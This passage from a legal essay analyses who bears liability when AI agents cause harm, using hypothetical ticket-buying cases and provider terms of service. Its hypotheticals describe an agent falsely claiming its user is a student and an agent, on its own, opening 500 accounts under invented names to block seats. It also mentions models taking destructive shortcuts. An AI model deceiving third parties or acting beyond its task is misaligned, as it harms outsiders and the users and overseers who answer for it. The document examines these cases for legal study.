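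Some coding agents already ask for permission before they edit files, run commands or use the network. Yao points out that these checks are designed around technical risks, so an agent might need permission to install a program but not to promise $31,000 by e-mail. A single permission screen at the start is little use for an agent that runs for weeks and activates itself on a schedule. Yao accepts that researchers still need to test whether users will keep reading the confirmation requests.

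### Reading human fault from the system

Where Yao starts from the relationship between the user and the agent, Mukherjee and Chang start from the system itself. They call their approach "operational agency". It is a legal fiction, meaning that a court would talk about the software as if it had certain human qualities in order to reach a result, without believing that it has them. The court would examine three of its features:

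| Feature of the system | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| How it pursues goals | Intent |
| How it predicts the results of its actions | Foresight |
| What safeguards it has | Reasonable care |

The court would then draw a graph connecting the system's behaviour to the people and companies that shaped it, including any business that adjusted the model between its development and its deployment. The connections would help the court decide how much fault each party bears. Mukherjee and Chang apply this method to cases involving car crashes, hiring software and price-fixing algorithms, among others.

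In the case of the ticket agent that falsely claims its user is a student, for example, a court might find that the agent lied only after the normal price exceeded $100, which suggests that the lie served its goal. It might also find that the agent had predicted the seller would not check. The court would then look for the human decisions behind this behaviour. The user had only set a price limit, but the developer might have rewarded the model for completing tasks without penalising lies, or the deployer might have removed a rule against false statements.

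Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law has used similar fictions. Courts attribute the intentions of senior managers to a company, although a company has no mind. Roman law did not treat slaves as legal persons, but it made their masters answer for business the slaves conducted. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered. If the slave had been managing a separate fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. A modern legislature could borrow the second rule by limiting a user's liability to the budget they gave the agent, though a victim with a larger loss could not recover the rest from the user.

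#### Whose intent is it?

The danger is that the software's apparent intent is substituted for a person's real intent. Evidence that the agent used the lie as a means of getting cheap tickets does not show that anyone at the deployer had the state of mind that fraud requires. Company law only partly supports this substitution, because there a court attributes to the company what a human manager actually thought.

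Mukherjee and Chang reply that their fiction is "permeable", meaning that the court looks through the software to the human choices behind it and uses the three features only as evidence. In that form the approach is useful for negligence. If a developer's system regularly uses deception to finish tasks, this is strong evidence that the developer should have tested or trained it differently, but much less convincing proof of deliberate wrongdoing. Mukherjee and Chang also call the system's goal-seeking a "proxy for intent", which could lead courts to skip the step of finding a person who had the intent.

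A court would need records of how the developer trained and tested the model, the deployer's instructions and safety settings, and probably an expert to explain them. The companies hold most of this evidence, so a claimant with only the ticket seller's records would find it very hard to draw the graph.

### Judging care when there is no intention

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, take a simpler approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would judge the software's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions in it, and would hold the people who design, deploy and use it to those standards. Otherwise, companies could have software do the work to escape the many rules that make liability depend on what someone meant or knew. In Ayres and Balkin's view, replacing a human assistant with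 an AI should not reduce the care a person owes to others.

Under this principle, the ticket agent's statement falls below the standard if a careful human assistant would not have called the user a student. The court would then ask which company or person could reasonably have prevented the statement. It would not need to decide whether the agent "wanted" to deceive the seller.

Ayres and Balkin would also change how courts handle copyright. Deciding who copied what, prompt by prompt, is slow when a system produces millions of outputs. They suggest treating a company's practices as fair use if it took reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering its training data and output. Japan's guidance on generative AI gives companies a similar incentive.

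The strongest objection to Ayres and Balkin's view concerns their example from libel law. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no freedom of speech to protect, so a court should treat a false output more like a badly designed product. But people use software to speak. If a small newspaper uses an agent to research a politician, a lower standard of fault for the agent's mistakes could frighten the newspaper as well as the developer.

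One reply is to apply the objective standard to the company that built the system and keep the existing protection for a person who publishes its output in their own name. The developer would have to take reasonable steps to prevent invented accusations, while a newspaper that printed one would be liable to a public figure only if it knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This is workable when there is a human editor, but it is less clear what protection, if any, a newspaper should have if its agent publishes stories that nobody has read.

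Judges also cannot apply an objective standard where a statute requires intent, as the CFAA does, unless Congress changes the statute. So Ayres and Balkin offer a good guide for negligence law and new legislation, but they do not let today's courts avoid every intent requirement.

Their approach requires more general evidence than the record of a single task. A court would want to know what risks the company had found, which precautions it considered, what they would have cost, and how it responded to complaints. The company has nearly all of this information, but a claimant could prove some of it from public research and competitors' products, without seeing the log of the incident.

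### The case for holding the user responsible

The user decides to delegate the task, knows its purpose and benefits from it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know what each customer has at stake. A user who connects an agent to a bank account or a live database creates a risk that did not exist when the developer released the model. If someone else always pays for the damage, users will have less reason to limit what the agent can do or check its work.

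There is also an economic argument for lighter developer liability. Developers receive only part of the value their models create; the rest goes to users and users' customers. If developers had to pay for all the harm, they might refuse useful tasks, raise prices or monitor customers more closely. A large company could absorb the cost of lawsuits, but a small one might have to leave the market, and a group that publishes free models has no revenue to pay with.

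Senator Cynthia Lummis turned part of this argument into a bill in June 2025. Her RISE Act would give developers conditional protection from liability in return for publishing information about their models' training and specifications. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine such protection with disclosure. The bill is aimed at AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. These professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and the published information would help them judge when to trust the model.

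The law already treats some professionals this way. Yao cites American cases on prescription drugs, in which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, then defended it when others questioned whether the cases existed. The lawyers could have checked a legal database in minutes, so holding them responsible made sense whether or not the chatbot should have carried a better warning.

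This argument is strongest when a qualified person reviews the AI's output before it can cause harm, but many people use agents to avoid that review. Defenders of the shield could reply that the user chose to leave the agent alone overnight. That is fair if the user is a software company that gave the agent access to live data. It is less fair if the user is a private person who could not have known that the model tends to take destructive shortcuts. If only the developer knows this, holding the user liable gives the wrong party a reason to be careful.

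A shield that depends on disclosure partly deals with this problem, because a developer that hid the tendency would lose its protection. The court would then have to establish what the developer knew and disclosed, and it would also need the user's prompts, the permissions they granted and any warnings they saw. Users may have some of these records, but only the developer can show what it knew and did not publish.

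### Who has the evidence?

The evidence for a single incident is usually spread over several places:

| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction and later messages | What the user asked for and when they learned of a problem | The deployer, and often the user |
| Standing instructions and permission settings | What the agent was free to do, and who decided that | The deployer, with some settings visible to the user |
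| Log of the agent's steps and approvals | Which step caused the harm and whether anyone confirmed it | The deployer, or the user if the agent runs on the user's computer |
| Training records, test results and incident reports | What the developer knew about the model's habits | The developer |
| Records of the website or server the agent contacted | What arrived, and from which computer | The site's owner, who may be the victim |

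The company with the best evidence often has the most to lose from it, and may have decided in advance what to log and how soon to delete the log. An outsider, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, is in the worst position because they may not even know that an agent was involved.

Yao would require whoever controls the logging to preserve prompts, steps, approvals and permissions in a form that reveals tampering. If the log is missing or suspiciously incomplete, a court could assume the missing records would have hurt that party's case, or make that party prove what happened. American courts already use similar measures against people who destroy evidence. Yao would go further by treating poor logging as evidence of a defective design, even if nobody deleted anything. The EU directive similarly presumes a defect when a company does not disclose the evidence it has.

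A duty to log everything an agent does would create a privacy risk. If an agent reads e-mail and makes payments, its log will hold a lot of private information about its user and everyone who writes to them, and thieves would want it. Deployers could reduce this risk by keeping a detailed record of high-risk steps, such as payments and deletions, and a shorter one of the rest.

People who run open-source agents at home control their own logs, so a strict duty to preserve them would fall on these users, although many would not know how. They could also edit or delete the logs before anyone asked for them. A fair court would expect much less from them than from a company serving a million customers, but it would have less reason to trust the logs they produced.

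Even a complete log may not explain why the agent acted as it did. Some models write out their reasoning, but what they write does not always match what led to the choice. This is a bigger problem for Mukherjee and Chang, who need to know what the system was pursuing and predicting, than for Yao, who asks mostly about visible goals, steps and permissions. A court cannot always find the explanation by giving the agent the same instruction again, because the company may have retired the model, and the same model can behave differently on a second attempt. Tests that the developer ran before the incident may be the best evidence of how the model tended to behave, but a claimant may be unable to obtain them.

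## What do the tests give in concrete cases, and who finally pays?

Suppose again that a user asks an AI agent for two tickets to Saturday's show for under $100, but this time something goes wrong. The deployer is a start-up that runs the agent and its browser on its own servers and rents the model from a separate developer. Small changes in the facts, such as what the user typed or whose computer the agent ran on, can change who counts as the actor.

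Courts have not ruled on most of these situations. The karaoke rule and the volitional conduct requirement are copyright doctrines, so anyone applying them to payments and accounts has to argue by analogy.

### The user orders a fraud

The user has bought a stolen card number and tells the agent to pay with it. The agent does so, the bank later reverses the payment, and the seller loses the price of two seats.

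The user is the actor, because the instruction already contained everything that made the purchase wrongful. The user is also the actor under the volitional conduct requirement, because the user chose the card and ordered the payment. Criminal law also treats someone who works through an innocent agent as the offender.

The karaoke rule gives a less clear answer. The start-up manages the browser and earns a subscription, so a court that looked only at management and profit could find that the start-up made the payment. The music school decision counts against this, because the user was acting voluntarily and for a private purpose. Even if the start-up were treated as having made the payment, it would not be guilty of fraud, because fraud requires a guilty mind and nobody at the start-up knew about the card.

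The start-up could still be liable for helping. Yao relies on section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of American injury law, which makes people liable for another's wrong in three situations:

1. They act with the wrongdoer under a common plan.
2. They knowingly give the wrongdoer substantial help.
3. They give substantial help while breaching a duty of their own.

The start-up did not plan the fraud with the user or know about it, but the last situation requires neither a shared plan nor knowledge. If a careful company would have blocked a payment after the user described the card as stolen, the start-up may be liable together with the user.

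A negligence claim would raise much the same question. The start-up would argue that the user's deliberate crime was the real cause of the loss, but companies install fraud checks because some users will attempt fraud. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), for example, prohibits using the agent to defraud, scam or mislead others. A rule like this helps a company show that it did not encourage fraud, but also makes it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen any.

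### The ticket site forbids agents

Now the request is innocent, but the seller's terms ban AI agents and the start-up's browser does not identify itself as one. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon argued that agents must be open about what they are doing so that a shop can monitor them and restrict those that put its customers' data at risk.

The result depends on which computer contacts the site. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the user's computer did, but here the start-up's does, so an American court could find that the start-up entered the site. The karaoke rule supports that answer more strongly, because the start-up manages the whole visit and the user's request would have no effect without the start-up.

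The Ninth Circuit said in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA, so a seller that wants to rely on the statute should first tell the start-up specifically to stay off its site.

If the user has agreed to the seller's terms, using the agent may breach that contract. The start-up may be liable for inducing the breach if it knew about the ban and disguised its agent to get around it. A negligence claim adds little, because the start-up acted deliberately and the sale of two tickets cost the seller almost nothing. The seller mainly wants a court order to keep the agent out.

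Some shops allow AI agents and hold customers responsible for what the agents do. According to SlashGear, Target treats what an AI agent does on a customer's behalf as the customer's own act. If the ticket seller had similar terms and the agent bought the wrong seats, the seller would treat the purchase as the user's own.

### The agent opens false accounts

In this version, the cheapest pair of seats costs exactly $100, so the agent waits for the price to fall. The site limits each customer to four tickets. To stop anyone else from buying the cheap seats, the agent opens 500 accounts in invented names, reserves four seats with each, and keeps renewing the reservations. The price does not fall, and 2,000 seats at $50 each stay empty. The user knows nothing about the accounts.

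Under the karaoke rule, the start-up is probably the actor, because its servers opened the accounts and it could have stopped them. Its best reply is that the agent was serving the user's purpose, which the scholar Ryu would treat as important. However, the user wanted only two of the 2,000 seats.

The volitional conduct requirement gives no clear answer. If the court asks who pressed the button, only the user did. If it asks whose conduct was the more significant cause, the start-up's decision to let the agent create accounts matters more than the user's request, which never mentioned accounts.

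Secondary liability for fraud fails for lack of a primary wrongdoer, unless the user discovered the accounts and told the agent to keep going.

Who acted may matter more under a statute that doesn't expressly require intent. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids getting around technical controls that enforce a site's ticket limits. Only the authorities can enforce the Act, so the seller would get no compensation under it. But the authorities would have to decide whether the user or the start-up had got around the limit.

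The seller's best claim is negligence against the start-up, which could easily have made the agent ask before opening an account or prevented it from opening more than one. The developer may share the blame if it had seen the model invent identities in its own tests and did not warn the start-up. The user was not careless unless the product had given a clear warning or an earlier task had gone wrong in the same way.

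### The same agent runs at home

Suppose the user gives the same instruction and the agent opens the same 500 accounts, but no start-up is involved. The user has installed free agent software and an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a home computer.

The user is now probably the actor under both copyright tests. The user manages the computer, stands to benefit from the tickets, and is the only person whose conduct is closely connected to the accounts. The developer cannot see the task or stop it. Like the programmer of Winny, it has released software that other people run, so it would be liable for helping only if it knew much more about how they were using the tool.

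A negligence claim against the user is stronger than before, because the user has taken over the deployer's job of deciding what the agent may do. A court should still expect less from a hobbyist than from a company with engineers. The developer could be negligent if it released the model without disclosing a dangerous behavior it had found in testing. It cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded, so its testing and warnings before release matter more.

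The table gives the likely results. All of them are analysis, apart from the Ninth Circuit's preliminary ruling.

| | User orders a fraud | Site forbids agents | False accounts, start-up's servers | False accounts, home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Karaoke rule** | Arguably the start-up, but it has no guilty mind | Probably the start-up | Probably the start-up | Probably the user |
| **Volitional conduct** | User | Possibly the start-up | Unclear | Probably the user |
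| **Secondary liability** | Start-up, if it knew or carelessly left out a safeguard | Start-up, if it knowingly induced a breach of contract | Nobody, unless the user found out and carried on | Nobody, unless the user found out and a helper knew |
| **Negligence** | Possibly the start-up | Little to add | Start-up, perhaps the developer | Perhaps the user, perhaps the developer |
| **Most likely actor** | User | Start-up | Start-up | User |
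| **Deciding fact** | The instruction was itself unlawful | The start-up's servers contact the site | The start-up let the agent open accounts without asking | Only the user could limit or stop the agent |
| **Has a court ruled?** | No | Only on a browser on the user's computer, where the user was probably the one entering | No | No |

### Where the karaoke rule helps

The karaoke rule works best for agents that a company hosts, such as Google's Gemini Agent. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Gemini uses its own live web browser and saves "remote browser data", including the cookies that keep a user signed in to websites. The user can delete this data, but while a task is running, the user's instructions reach a ticket site only through the browser that Google provides.

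The operator in *Rokuraku II* was in a similar position, because its customers' orders had no effect without the step it carried out. An agent's operator arguably does more, because its system also chooses how to fill the order.

For hosted agents, the rule also means that someone counts as the actor even when the user did not choose the act and no employee noticed it. It places responsibility on a business that can change the product, and the injured person doesn't have to find out what an anonymous user meant by a short instruction.

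But the analogy with *Rokuraku II* is not exact, since the company in that case also supplied the broadcasts, while a ticket agent's operator supplies neither the tickets nor the website. A court that limited *Rokuraku II* to services resembling a jukebox, as Ryu proposes, might decide that the operator had provided only a machine.

### Where it strains

A developer that only supplies the model is a harder case. If it offers the model as a service, its servers may produce every decision the agent makes, so its contribution is essential too. But the start-up decides which tools to connect, what the agent may do with them and when to stop it. In *Club Cat's Eye*, the singing depended on whoever had recorded the tapes, but the Supreme Court attributed it to the bar, which managed the evening. By the same reasoning, a developer should not count as the actor merely because the agent could not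 work without its model.

The rule is even less useful against the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer manages nothing after the download. If the rule applies to anyone, it applies to the person who runs the agent, so an injured stranger may have a claim only against a private individual who cannot pay.

The rule also does not establish the state of mind that fraud requires. Even if a court said that the start-up "made" the false statements on the 500 accounts, it could find fraud only if a person knew they were false.

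The rule is also less necessary outside copyright. Japanese courts used it partly to fill a gap in the Copyright Act, but for damages, Article 719 of the Civil Code already makes people who incite or assist a wrong jointly liable with the wrongdoer. A seller who wants compensation for empty seats would do better to prove the start-up's carelessness than to argue about who opened the accounts.

Justice Kanetsuki's opinion in *Rokuraku II* supports this caution, since he was describing how to interpret verbs such as "copy" and "perform", not proposing a general theory of who is responsible for machines.

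### Would every cloud service become the actor?

The most common objection is that the rule would apply to every cloud service, because they all manage servers for profit. *MYUTA* gives the objection some basis, because an online storage service is not very different from a server that passes customers' own songs to their phones.

Later decisions give a court several ways to avoid that result. Under *Rokuraku II*, making copying easier does not by itself make someone the copier, and Kanetsuki's opinion implies that proof of management and profit should not settle the question. The music schools won even though they chose the pieces and charged for lessons. In the United States, the majority in *Aereo* left the question of cloud storage undecided.

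The ticket buyer might use any of three services. One stores tickets that the user uploads. Another rents the user a server, on which the user installs an open-weight agent. The third offers a ready-made agent that finds and buys the tickets. All three companies manage their equipment and charge a fee, but only the third also provides the system that decides how to carry out the request.

A sensible limit would therefore be to treat a company as the actor only if its system determined the harmful part of what happened, at the time it happened. No court has adopted this test, and the line will not always be clear. If a storage service adds an agent that reorganises its customers' files and the agent deletes the wrong folder, the company may be the actor for the deletion even though it was not the actor when the customer uploaded the files. The 2016 decision about the live music bar also shows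 how easily a Japanese court can call something "essential".

### How several parties share one loss

Several parties can be responsible for the same harm. Yao notes that people tend to blame either the user or the company that built the AI, although injury law has long had ways to divide a loss between them.

Under **joint and several liability**, each responsible party is liable to the claimant for the whole loss. The claimant can choose whom to pursue but cannot collect more than the total. A party that has paid more than its share can seek **contribution** from the others. An **indemnity** usually comes from a contract in which one party promises to cover another's losses, whatever their shares of fault.

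A defendant can recover contribution only from someone who was also liable to the claimant. If a court decides that the developer owed the ticket seller no duty, the start-up cannot recover a share from the developer merely because the model behaved badly. Someone who meant to cause the harm may lose the right to contribution. Under California law, the user who ordered the fraud could not seek contribution from the start-up, but the start-up could seek it from the user.

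#### The empty seats, in dollars

In the case of the 500 false accounts on the start-up's servers, the 2,000 empty seats cost the seller $100,000. If the court allows a negligence claim for lost sales, which many American courts would not, it might find the start-up 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the user 10%. The user might bear a share for ignoring a warning from an earlier task.

If everyone can pay, the start-up ends up paying $60,000, the developer $30,000 and the user $10,000. The seller could collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which would then recover $70,000 from the other two.

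Now suppose the start-up has gone bankrupt and has no insurance. Someone has to bear its $60,000, and the result depends on the local rule:

| | Joint liability, missing share divided | Joint liability, missing share not divided | Each party owes only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up (60% at fault) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer (30%) | $75,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| User (10%) | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
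| Seller's uncompensated loss | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |

In the first column, the developer and the user divide the missing $60,000 in proportion to their fault, three to one, so the developer pays an extra $45,000 and the user an extra $15,000. A California appeals court adopted this approach in 1983. In the second column, the seller has collected everything from the developer, which can recover only the original $10,000 share from the user.

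In 1986, California voters limited joint liability to financial losses, so defendants pay only their own share of harm such as pain and distress. Florida has largely abolished joint liability. Texas generally applies it only to defendants more than 50% at fault. In this example, the Texas rule would not help the seller, because the only defendant above 50% is the bankrupt start-up.

Requiring a developer with 30% of the fault to pay $75,000 or more keeps the seller, who did nothing wrong, from losing $60,000, though it may seem harsh. If the seller had carelessly allowed one computer to open 500 accounts, a court could reduce the whole award before dividing it. A 10% reduction would leave $90,000 to share.

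### What the providers' terms say

Large AI companies use their contracts to make the customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI calls some of its agents "dots", and its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions that dots take on their behalf, including purchases. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, records these duties as new on 30 September 2026 in *Apps Used At Own Risk*.

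Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover actions that its services take for a user, such as operating software, and warn that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms apply only to business customers.

| | OpenAI, individual users | Anthropic, individual users | Google, Gemini Enterprise Business Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible for the agent's actions?** | The user | The user, for "all Actions" | The customer, who is "solely responsible" |
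| **What must the customer do?** | Set limits, review actions and watch for payment errors | Independently check before relying on actions | Configure and supervise the agents, and authorise their access |
| **Must the customer cover the provider's losses from other people's claims?** | Only if it is a business or organisation | Yes, even if the user is a private individual | Yes, under Google's general terms for business users |

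The indemnity row matters most to a private person. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic asks every user to cover losses related to their use of the service or its actions. For Google, ConductAtlas quotes the general terms, which require business users to defend and indemnify the company. ConductAtlas' *User Must Indemnify Company Entities* finds similar clauses on 225 of the 343 platforms it tracks, including Perplexity's.

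All three providers describe their agents as acting on the customer's behalf. A user would have only a weak argument that the company has therefore agreed to be their agent and owes them a duty of loyalty. The phrase is part of the legal definition of agency, but the contracts use it for software or services, and the companies do not promise to put the user's interests first or to follow the user's directions in everything. The Australian judges in the Optus case rejected a similar argument.

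#### Why the terms do not bind the ticket seller

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a car-hire company makes a customer accept responsibility for the brakes, a pedestrian injured when the brakes fail can still sue the company. Likewise, the ticket seller can claim its full $100,000 from the start-up, whatever terms the user accepted when signing up. The clause does not make the user the actor either, though a clear warning in the terms could be evidence that the user knew of the risk.

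The terms can still determine who finally bears the loss. Suppose the start-up is solvent and has copied Anthropic's consumer terms. The seller sues the user, whose name was on the original request, and collects the full $100,000. The user then seeks the start-up's $60,000 share. But those terms cap the company's total liability to a user at the fees from the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap is $120. Under OpenAI's terms, which count 12 months of fees, it would be $240.

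The developer might rely on the same limit, because Anthropic's terms extend it to the companies that supply Anthropic. A user who was only 10% at fault could therefore end up paying almost the whole bill. If the seller sued the start-up instead, the start-up could try to recover the full $100,000 from the user under the indemnity clause.

Courts may not enforce contract terms that shift or limit liability. American courts usually require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, and a California statute prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or deliberate harm. Japan's Consumer Contract Act invalidates clauses that release a business from all liability to a consumer, or that limit its liability for gross negligence. The EU's new product liability rules do not let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured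 person by contract, but they do not cover lost ticket sales.

#### Between the start-up and the developer

Businesses have less protection from such clauses than consumers do. Suppose the start-up pays the seller $100,000 and wants the developer's $30,000 share, and its contract with the developer is like Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic promises to defend its business customers against claims that their authorised use of its models violates someone's intellectual property, but it makes no similar promise about false accounts.

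The contract also limits most other liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. If the start-up had paid the developer $10,000 in that period, it might recover at most $10,000 of the $30,000. It would then bear $80,000 after collecting the user's share, although the court had found it only 60% at fault. The developer could argue that it owes even less, because the contract excludes claims for lost revenue.

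The promise about intellectual property is also limited. If the agent had copied a film instead, the start-up could ask the developer to defend it. But Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its model with technology from elsewhere. A ticket agent is such a combination because the start-up has connected the model to its own browser and tools. The developer could argue that the copying came from those tools, and the start-up would have to show that it came from the model.
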